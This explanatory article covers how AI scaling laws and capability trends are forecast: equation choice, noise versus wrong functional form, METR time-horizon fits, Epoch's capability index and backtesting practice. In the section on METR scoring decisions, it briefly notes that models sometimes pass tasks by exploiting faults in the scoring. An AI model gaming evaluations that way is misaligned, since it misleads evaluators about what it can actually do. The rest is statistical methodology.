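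The Skaling researchers' results allow a fairer comparison of the Farseer and Chinchilla equations, because the team proposed neither. Neither equation is clearly better. Farseer was about three times as accurate on the 112 runs. But when the held-out models were trained on more text than similar-sized models in the fit, Farseer's error was 4.13% on its own grid and 4.45% on Meta's, compared with 1.98% and 1.44% for Chinchilla.

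Bryant and Liu fitted six equations, including their own, to five published sets of language models and four new experiments. Their equation had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. They also reproduced Farseer's accurate forecasts for much larger models, which supports the figure Li and colleagues reported. Their own equation's forecasts for those models were more accurate still.

One of the other equations was a variant of Chinchilla by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeated text counts for less than new text. It forecast the highest-compute runs better than the original in all five published datasets, though the margins were often small. On the Farseer runs, for example, its error was 1.7%, compared with 2.2% for the original.

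How far a forecast extends beyond the fitted runs can matter as much as the choice of equation. When Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, its predictions of loss for models with 6.4 billion parameters were off by 0.60%. The error fell to 0.06% after they added models with up to 5.4 billion parameters to the fit.

Equations with errors below 1% can also have opposite implications for how to train larger models. The Skaling equation, fitted to the Farseer runs, implies that developers should use fewer tokens per parameter as compute grows, while Li and colleagues conclude from Farseer that developers should use more. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the optimum is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla equation, fitted to the same runs, and 20 to 40 under the Skaling equation. The largest run in the grid used thousands of times less compute than that,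 so the held-out runs can't show which equation is right.

### Noisy constants and a wrong equation

A forecast can be wrong because noise in the results has shifted the fitted constants, or because the equation has the wrong form. The usual formula for forecast uncertainty includes only the effect of noise.

For a straight line fitted to K runs, the forecast at a new point x* is

forecast = ȳ + b(x* - x̄)

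where ȳ is the average result, x̄ is the average of the x values and b is the fitted slope. Suppose each result has independent noise with variance s². The average ȳ then has variance s²/K. The slope is a weighted sum of the results, with weights (x_i - x̄)/Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x_i - x̄)², so its variance is s²/Sxx. The weights add up to zero, which makes the slope uncorrelated with the average. The two variances therefore simply add:

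forecast variance = s²[1/K + (x* - x̄)²/Sxx]

This is the uncertainty in the height of the line. A new run also has its own noise, which adds another s².

In the five-scale example with one run per scale, K is 5, x̄ is 2 and Sxx is 10. At x = 6, the bracket is 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8. If repeated runs are known to have a standard deviation of 0.001 in ln L, the standard error is 0.001 × √1.8, or about 0.0013. The 95% interval around the line's forecast of 1.36 is therefore only about 1.357 to 1.365.

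The true loss of 1.72 is 0.23 higher in ln L than the predicted loss, a gap of about 170 standard errors. A hundred runs at each scale would cut the standard error to a tenth but leave the gap at 0.23.

A team without repeated runs would have to estimate the noise from the residuals, and would get 0.061 instead of 0.001. The 95% interval for a new run at x = 6 would then be 0.98 to 1.89, which is wide enough to contain the true loss. At x = 10 the interval would miss the true loss of 1.70, because its upper end is 1.54.

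### The right equation with uncertain constants

If the team fits a power law with a floor to the same five runs, the curve error disappears and the forecast is centred on the truth. The standard error at x = 6, from the usual approximation for curved equations, is about 0.0014 in ln L, almost the same as for the straight line.

This good result depends on the range of the data. If the five runs are evenly spaced between x = 0 and x = 2, the standard error at x = 6 rises to about 0.0053, even though the equation is still right and the noise hasn't changed. The error rises because, over a short range, a curve with a high floor and a steep exponent looks much like one with a low floor and a shallow exponent. With the larger noise of 0.011 from the earlier example, the standard error would be about 0.06, or roughly 0.1 in loss, which is six times the excess loss remaining at x = 6.

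The floor also depends on the choice of equation. Fitted to Meta's own runs, the Chinchilla equation gives a floor of 1.75 and the Skaling equation gives 1.14. The Skaling researchers explain that k and the floor both affect how the curve flattens, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to stop falling, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent.

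Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss from very small models compounds small errors. For example, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by about 9% over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and any error in the estimated loss floor adds to this.

Better experiments can reduce such errors before anyone chooses an equation. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to results from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with 268 million. Choosing the best settings for each combination of model size and amount of training text halved the squared forecast error. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced it by 98%. How they counted parameters made little difference.

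Even so, they prefer to use small models to compare designs rather than to forecast an exact loss. In one case, they tested where to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. The small experiments showed that placing these layers before the main operations of each block worked better as models grew. That conclusion required knowing only which curve would be lower.

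### Searching for every good fit

Researchers usually report the single best set of constants their optimizer finds. Mlodozeniec and Frei asked what other sets would fit equally well. They call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models fitting the same data about equally well.

Researchers took four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data, each with between 81 and 149 runs. They fitted the Chinchilla equation to each set in the standard way, starting an optimizer from 3,125 points and keeping the best result. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, looking for those that gave the highest and lowest forecasts of loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Reaching the same loss would take between 14 and 146 times as much compute on the pessimistic curve as on the optimistic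 one, depending on the dataset.

These ranges are not confidence intervals. Any set of constants that did at least as well as the standard fit counted as equally good, and the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so some of the width comes from poor optimization. If the noise were normally distributed and the fit used ordinary least squares, a statistical test couldn't reject a fit with 2% more squared error than the best one on any of these datasets, but it would easily reject one with 180% more. The ranges could also be too narrow, because the search for the highest and lowest forecasts may have missed more extreme ones.

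To find out how good the best possible fit is, Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound. They first rewrite the equation so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss at the training runs. For one input, this gives

L = E + G r^s

where s is the natural logarithm of compute relative to the smallest run, G is the excess loss at that run, and r is e^(-α). A "box" is a range of values for each constant. The lowest values in a box give its lowest possible prediction for every run, and the highest values give its highest. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding up these unavoidable errors gives a minimum error for the whole box.

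In the five-scale example, if a box contains only curves with a floor of at least 1.8, they all predict a loss above 1.8 at x = 4. The observed loss there is 1.763, so they all miss by at least 2%. With noise of 0.1%, much better fits exist, so the algorithm can discard the whole box without trying the curves in it. It then splits the remaining boxes in half and repeats the process. It stops when no remaining box could contain a fit that beats the best one found by more than a chosen tolerance.

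The same method can find the highest and lowest forecasts among all the near-best fits, with a guarantee that no near-best fit within the range of constants searched gives a more extreme forecast. Each search took less than a minute with three constants. The Chinchilla equation has five, which required too much computation, so the ranges for the real datasets don't have this guarantee.

Mlodozeniec and Frei have a guaranteed result for a synthetic dataset, which they designed to be ambiguous. It has ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% noise. Two fits of a power law with a floor had almost the same error, but at 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute they implied for the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Among all fits with errors within 1% of the lowest possible, the forecast loss at that scale ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

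The true loss at the forecast point is about 0.045, well below the lowest forecast in this range. It comes from the formula the researchers used to generate the data, a broken power law with no floor whose slope changes from -0.47 to -0.33 partway through the data. A power law with a floor can match this change of slope only by having the loss level off towards the floor. The guaranteed range includes every good fit of that equation, but it misses the true loss because it accounts only for uncertainty in the constants, and the equation itself is wrong.

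### Why a small gap in loss is a large gap in compute

To calculate the compute ratios, an analyst picks a target loss, finds the compute at which each curve reaches it, and divides the larger number by the smaller. If the curves are nearly flat, a small difference in loss between them produces a large compute ratio.

In the Chinchilla equation, for example, a hundred times as much compute lowers the loss by only 6% between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. For small gaps, the relation is approximately

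ln(compute ratio) ≈ gap in loss / [a(L - E)]

where a is the exponent and L - E is the excess loss. A gap of 0.02 in loss is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in compute at 10^22 FLOP and about 3 at 10^26. The same disagreement between two curves therefore looks worse in terms of compute as the curves flatten.

The compute ratio is the more useful measure for a developer who wants to know the budget needed to reach a target loss. For someone who already knows the budget and wants to forecast the finished model's loss, the gap in loss is more useful, and it is usually much smaller. In the synthetic example, though, the disagreement is serious on both measures, because the highest forecast of loss is twice the lowest.

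### Many constants and few runs

A more flexible equation can follow a bend that a simpler one misses, but every extra constant makes the forecast more sensitive to noise. The table shows this trade-off, in units of ln L, for forecasts at x = 6 in the five-scale example with one run per scale.

| Curve | Constants | Error from the curve's shape | Standard error, noise 0.001 | Standard error, noise 0.011 |
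|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | -0.23 | 0.0013 | 0.015 |
| Quadratic | 3 | +0.16 | 0.0040 | 0.044 |
| Cubic | 4 | -0.06 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | -0.01 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.015 |

Without noise, the fourth-degree polynomial forecasts very accurately, though a polynomial isn't guaranteed to do so. With noise of 0.011, its forecast is useless, because a typical error would double or halve the predicted loss. The power law with a floor has as many constants as the quadratic but forecasts far better at either noise level. The number of constants therefore matters less than whether the equation bends the right way.

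Caballero and colleagues found something similar with real models. Besides their unified law, they tested a single product of broken power laws, which can approximate every curve the unified law can if it has enough breaks. It usually forecast less accurately. In one test, on common-sense reasoning questions, its error was 0.265 in the logarithm of the error rate, compared with 0.052 for the less flexible Chinchilla equation and 0.012 for the unified law.

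A team can also use less compute to fit an equation if the equation has the right structure. The Skaling researchers refitted their equation using only small models and models trained on little text, which took about a fifth of the compute of Meta's full grid. The error on the three runs beyond the full grid rose from 0.70% to 1.15%, while the Chinchilla equation's error rose from 5.17% to 14.63%. But three runs are a small test, and the extra constant helped much less when the observed interaction between model size and amount of text was weak. On the original Chinchilla data, the Skaling equation was slightly worse than the Chinchilla equation at forecasting larger models and slightly better at forecasting longer training.

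Fitting a broken law also requires choosing how many breaks to include. Caballero and colleagues choose the number by fitting to some of the smaller runs and checking the forecasts against other small runs they held back. This guards against adding breaks to fit noise, but it can't reveal a break that has no visible effect on any of the runs.

Caballero and colleagues tested whether a fitted curve can forecast a break in the trend, using a puzzle in which a small network must learn which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer. The network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, then improves. They forecast the improvement accurately after averaging more than 100 random seeds at each point. They then simulated noiseless data, equivalent to averaging unlimited seeds, and the forecast still failed when the fitted points were too far from the break.

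## How does the choice of curve change forecasts made over time?

Many public forecasts plot capability against a model's release date instead of its training compute. Release dates are public, whereas outsiders often have to estimate compute. But a curve over time combines the effects of several changes that have happened together, so it can fail when one of them slows down, even if the relationship between capability and compute hasn't changed.

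### What a release date absorbs

Suppose a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute, developers increase compute by g powers of ten a year, and better methods add m points a year. The slope over time is then

bg + m

An analyst can estimate this sum from the trend, but not its parts. If developers run short of chips and g halves, progress will slow, and the analyst could not have predicted this from the earlier trend.

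Analysts also usually keep only the models that beat every earlier release. These record scores are partly luck, and luck tends to raise the best score more when developers release more models. More frequent releases can therefore look like faster progress, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its analysis with values interpolated for every day.

The residuals of successive records aren't independent either. Each record has to beat the last, so if the trend line rises 14 points a year, the residual of a record set a month after another can be at most 1.2 points lower than the earlier one's. After a lucky record, models exactly on trend don't count as records until one of them beats it. Successive records also tend to be set on the same test questions, often by models from the same developer, so they share errors. The usual formula for a trend's uncertainty assumes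 independent residuals, so the interval it gives can be too narrow.

### The two fits behind METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend over release dates. It tracks each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this isn't how long a model can work unattended, and that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

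METR first fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, is h/4^(1/β). METR then fits a straight line to ln h against release date for the record-setting models. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by that line's slope.

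If the first stage fits poorly, the second stage still treats its result as data. *How to game the METR plot* gives an early example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks that take humans one to two hours and never on tasks that take two to four hours. Its fitted horizon was 59 minutes, even though it succeeded more than half the time on somewhat longer tasks.

### METR's study of its own assumptions

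In a study published in March, METR (2026) tested how much the horizons depend on such choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February and which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

METR had just corrected a mistake in the first fit. Its software had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the quality of the fit, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's results come mostly from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and overestimates the horizon. Weak models' horizons were underestimated, so the mistake also exaggerated the growth from weak models to strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine had reported an original estimate of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6.

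The corrected curve still responds strangely to results on easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and because a steep logistic curve gives such failures a probability close to zero, the fitted curve ends up shallow. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper. This shortened the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved, and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over 2 hours.

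The two horizons in the unaltered fit imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the model would succeed 37% of the time on a 30-hour task, and METR's suite has no longer tasks. The 12-hour figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR tried about ten alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, a curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success, and smoothing methods that assume no equation. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and by a factor of about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most made the 50% horizon shorter. METR then left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

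The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. Using only the private tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. To correct for this, it added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Three other curves gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after the same correction, so some of the disagreement between curves may come from noisy lengths. But the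 method extrapolates beyond its data, and METR could not rule out any correction between 0 and 60% for frontier models.

These corrections change a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon by less than their size suggests. Cutting every model's horizon by 36% delays the forecast date by 0.64 doublings, or 12 weeks if the horizon doubles every 131 days. A correction that affects only the newest models matters more, because it also flattens the trend.

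Scoring decisions can change a model's time horizon more than the choice of curve does. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in its scoring, and METR's reviewers have to decide how to count those runs. Suppose that counting disputed runs as successes raises Opus 4.6's odds of success by half at every task length, so that its success rate on 12-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%. With a β of 0.6, its horizon would nearly double, which is a larger change than the factor of 1.5 between the alternative curves.

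### Wide intervals and too few long tasks

METR's intervals have become very wide for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) released its current suite with 228 tasks, up from 170, and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of the results. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
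|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | New | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | New | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 are the most informative because they show the same model on both suites. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the old one, and the interval shrank by almost two thirds on this measure. Much of the original width therefore came from a shortage of tasks that the model couldn't do. The new suite then had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. These wide intervals aren't evidence that stronger models behave more erratically.

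Even in the new suite, METR timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the original research's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be a statistical artefact.

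### Where the fitting window starts

An exponential trend has a single doubling time, but METR's estimate of it depends on which years the fit includes. The last column of the table extends each trend for one year from a 12-hour horizon.

| Models in the fit | Suite | Doubling time | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | New, with old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 196 days | 44 hours |
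| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days | 56 hours |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 days | 122 hours |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 206 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, and all of them assume an exponential curve. The doubling times date from January 2026, before METR corrected the penalty.

A later starting date excludes old models that may no longer be relevant, but leaves fewer data points. For the new suite since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to 58 to 128 hours after a year. The 89-day figure comes from even less data, and METR gives no interval for it.

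The new tasks also made the slope steeper, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The rate also varies between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of between two and six months in science questions, mathematics contests and software.

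METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

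Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give forecasts of 25, 36 and 62 hours for September, when OpenAI released Astra. The middle forecast is closest to a 40-hour work week. But METR had changed the tasks again by then, and the interval around the 12-hour starting point is wider than the spread of the three forecasts.

### Four shapes of trend

Other forecasters doubt that the trend is exponential. The table compares four made-up trends that all stand at 12 hours today and have a current doubling time of about 131 days.

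| Trend | A year ago | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.7 hours | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| Faster than exponential: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 2.4 hours | 103 hours | 2,553 hours |
| Piecewise: the doubling time becomes 196 days after a year | 1.7 hours | 83 hours | 301 hours |
| Levelling off at 200 hours | 1.6 hours | 66 hours | 159 hours |

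The four trends differ by a factor of 16 after two years, but a year ago they were all between 1.6 and 2.4 hours. METR's interval for o3, which OpenAI released ten months before Opus 4.6, runs from 1.2 to 3.4 hours, and one measurement that imprecise can't distinguish between the trends.

METR defends the exponential because it fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. (A hyperbola rises to infinity at a finite date, as the second trend in the table does after about 3.6 years.) METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve gives little information about its ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

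People who expect faster-than-exponential growth argue that AI systems increasingly do AI research, so each generation speeds up the next. The argument for a piecewise trend is based on reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and has been about tenfold since. It forecasts slower growth again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers can multiply their spending on it quickly while that share is small, but after that it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The November reports give a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

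In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to extrapolating any of these curves to real work. He cites OpenAI data showing that the 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, so each trend could be accurate for a different kind of work.

Forecasts can also be too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra's time horizon when answering without first writing out its reasoning was probably already 15 to 40 minutes, though few of the tasks were still hard enough to test it. An earlier forecast by the same team used data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median projection was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

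Epoch AI's report of April 2026 is the most systematic comparison of trend shapes. It fitted eight shapes to four measures of capability, including METR's horizon on a log scale. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated this. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out their reasoning before answering) and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. A single straight line fit best on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML.

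Epoch AI chose the two-line model knowing that reasoning models had arrived and that progress had sped up around the same time, which no forecaster would have known in early 2024. Its three accelerating measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because they can check answers automatically.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

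One of those measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(-α(C - D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. The fit estimates all three from benchmark results, without release dates or compute. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Since November 2026 it has used a Bayesian version of the fit that treats scores near 0% and 100% as less noisy.

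Because ECI combines easy and hard benchmarks, it can keep rising after models have nearly perfect scores on the easy ones. But the meaning of a point depends on the equation that relates ECI to benchmark scores. Under that equation, a 14-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on WeirdML and by about 19 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steeper curve. If ECI rises in a straight line over time, those odds therefore grow exponentially. With a different equation, the same scores could produce a curved trend instead.

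### Testing for a break in 2024

Epoch AI examined whether the index had started rising faster, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set records. Two joined straight lines fitted these records better than a single line, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at the break on 8 April 2024.

Epoch AI chose the break date by trying 5,000 candidates and keeping the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The fit with a break had an Akaike information criterion 5.2 points lower than the single line. With 17 records, this means the break removed about 42% of the squared residuals, which gives an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. If Epoch AI had named the date in advance, any F above 4.6 would have been significant at the 5% level, and the p-value would have been about 0.007.

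Searching for the break date requires a stricter threshold, because the best of many possible breaks will fit some of the noise. The sup-F test, for which the economist Donald Andrews published critical values in 1993, compares the largest F found with the largest F values that the same search would tend to find if the trend had not changed. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so trying 5,000 dates amounts to far fewer than 5,000 separate tests. For 17 independent, evenly spaced records with normal errors, a standard approximation puts the threshold for two joined lines at about 9.5 and the p-value at about 0.04, so the evidence for a break only narrowly passes the stricter test.

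Successive records aren't independent, so even this may be too generous. An analyst could check by simulating models that scatter around a single straight trend, keeping only those that set records, and finding the best break in each simulated history. The share of simulations with an F above 10 would be a fairer p-value.

Epoch AI resampled the real records 2,000 times, and the trend with a break had a better Akaike score than the straight trend in 90% of the samples. Because the resampled data keep any bend in the original data, the 90% measures how stable the finding is, not how often a straight trend would produce the same finding by chance. In a similar resampling, the 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the slope after the break was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the slope before it.

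METR's time-horizon data give some support, since the same method found a 40% acceleration in them, dated to October 2024, but the two datasets share many models. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a real acceleration may be gradual, in which case a precise date means little.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI split the records by type of model instead of searching for a date. With data up to 1 September 2026, the index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The 13 reasoning records show no obvious bend. Their residuals form eight same-sign streaks, compared with about 7.5 expected by chance.

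The line predicted 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra came out that day, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists it at 166. The forecast was close, but the interval spans about seven and a half months of progress at the current rate. The interval accounts for noise in the scores, uncertainty about the slope and scatter around the line, but not for any bend in the line.

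Which AI models a fit includes can matter as much as the shape of the curve. In November, METR used Anthropic's version of the index to assess how quickly Anthropic was progressing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Globaia, METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

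## Which tests should a capability forecast pass before it is trusted?

A forecaster can fit several curves to the same past results, and a close fit doesn't show which will hold for the next model. The order of the tests matters because each one relies on those before it. For example, a backtest proves little if the forecaster chose the target after seeing the results, as does a variance test if the curve is wrong.

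### Fix the target and the candidates first

Before fitting a curve, the forecaster should write down what result the forecast is about. A loss forecast should specify the compute, the recipe and the held-out text. A benchmark forecast should also specify how the model will be run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With a simple scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work), it solved about 33% of them. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A forecast that doesn't specify the scaffold could therefore be off by about 29 points even if the curve is correct.

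The plan should also list the candidate equations, the baseline, the results to hold out and the size of error that would count as failure. Otherwise the forecaster can keep revising these choices until a forecast passes. Canale recommends registering them publicly, along with a policy for departing from them. In Canale's pilot study of four kinds of AI risk, two were "undetermined" under rules fixed in advance. A researcher who could change the rules afterwards might have reported a trend for both. A fit made without a prior plan can still suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires new results.

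Canale also gives a formula for how precisely an experiment can measure a slope on log-log axes. With m model sizes spaced evenly over R powers of ten, the 95% margin is

± t s/√Sxx, where Sxx = (R ln 10)² m(m + 1)/[12(m - 1)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the residuals in natural logarithms, and t is the critical value from Student's t distribution with m - 2 degrees of freedom. Five sizes spread over two powers of ten give a margin of 0.87s, so if s is 0.01, the exponent is uncertain by about 0.009. Over three further powers of ten, this uncertainty alone changes the predicted loss by about 6%, even if the straight line is right.

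### Repeat some runs, then check the curve and the spread

The next step is to train replicates at two or more scales, ideally the smallest and the largest that the team can repeat. Replicates at one scale measure the noise there but can't show whether it changes with scale.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas recommend spending the money on more models of different sizes instead, since each new model has a new seed as well as a new size. This should improve the central forecast, but it doesn't separate noise from curve error. A team that needs a forecast interval should keep part of its budget for repe
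runs.

The forecaster then checks the residuals for patterns, using the lack-of-fit test if there are replicates. If there is a pattern, the forecaster corrects the curve before testing whether the variance changes with scale or differs between model families. If the variance is not constant, the forecast interval has to account for that.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
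| Bent residuals: positive over one range of compute, negative over another | Wrong functional form, wrong floor or errors in the recorded model sizes | Refit with rival equations and compare them on larger runs that none of them used |
| Fan within replicates: repeated runs spread further apart at larger scales | Growing run-to-run noise, or an ability that only some seeds acquire | Train more seeds at the larger scale and see whether the results form two groups |
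| Fan only across families: each family stays close to its own line | Different slopes, newer recipes, preparation for the benchmark or poor compute estimates | Fit each family separately, then test a small model from the family to be forecast |
| Fan on one scale only, such as log excess loss but not raw loss | A scale that stretches constant noise, or one floor for families that need several | Compare replicates in raw units and refit with separate floors |

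Several rows may apply to the same plot. The forecaster should give the most weight to replicates, because fitting the wrong curve or mixing model families can't increase the spread among them. Changing the measurement scale can, so the forecaster should compare replicates in the units of the forecast.

### Why random cross-validation flatters a forecast

In random cross-validation, an analyst randomly splits the runs into, say, five groups, fits the curve to four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been predicted. Most of the runs left out fall between runs used in the fit, so the procedure mainly tests how well the curve interpolates.

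In the five-scale example, leaving out one run at a time understates the straight line's extrapolation error. With three runs at each scale and negligible noise, this test gives a typical error of about 0.056 in ln L, but the real error is 0.14 one power of ten beyond the data and 0.33 three powers beyond.

Bryant and Liu used real runs to compare random five-fold cross-validation with a test on roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The Chinchilla equation had a higher error on the high-compute runs in eight of nine datasets. On the Farseer runs, its error rose from 0.009 to 0.022 in log loss.

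Random cross-validation can also favour the wrong equation. On small models trained on children's stories, it gave an error of 0.076 for Bryant and Liu's equation and 0.084 for Muennighoff's variant of Chinchilla. On the high-compute runs, the errors were 0.183 and 0.079, so the equation that did better in cross-validation had more than twice the forecasting error of the other.

A forecaster should hold out the largest scales, or the latest releases for forecasts over time. Checkpoints from the same training run should stay on the same side of the split, as should fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Otherwise the test set contains near copies of the fitted data. Any intermediate measure should also be calculated without the held-out data. When Pimpale and colleagues calculated a general capability score for a backtest, they used only data available up to the forecast date and left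 out the benchmark they were predicting.

If the errors on the held-out models are all in the same direction, the curve probably needs to change. Larger errors than expected in both directions suggest that the interval is too narrow. In either case, the revised forecast needs to be tested on new results.

### From one factor of ten to three

A successful backtest over one factor of ten in compute is weak evidence for a forecast over three factors of ten, because errors grow with distance, some faster than others. On a log axis, an error in the slope produces a miss three times as large at three times the distance. A missed bend can produce a miss about nine times as large, because its effect grows with the square of the distance. A bend that causes a miss of only 0.005 in ln L over one factor of ten, well within noise of 0.011, could cause a miss of 0.045 over three. A backtest also can't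 detect a break in the trend just beyond the range it covers.

Choshen's team forecast the loss of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, and found that the error grew as they extrapolated from smaller models. They took the effect of model size from an earlier study and estimated the other constants from smaller OPT models. The error was 15% when they extrapolated from a model with 30 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion, and 37% from 8.7 billion, a twentieth of the target's size.

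Long backtests are also scarce. Suppose a dataset covers five powers of ten in compute and a fit needs at least two of them. The forecaster can then run three short tests, predicting the third power of ten from the first two, the fourth from the first three, and the fifth from the first four. Only one test can span three powers of ten, by predicting the fifth from the first two. Even the "far extrapolation" test that Bryant and Liu ran on the Farseer data used models with just 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the runs in the fit.

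Passing a short backtest supports only a short forecast. A forecaster who extrapolates further should state the longest distance tested and treat any prediction beyond it as conditional on the curve continuing to hold.

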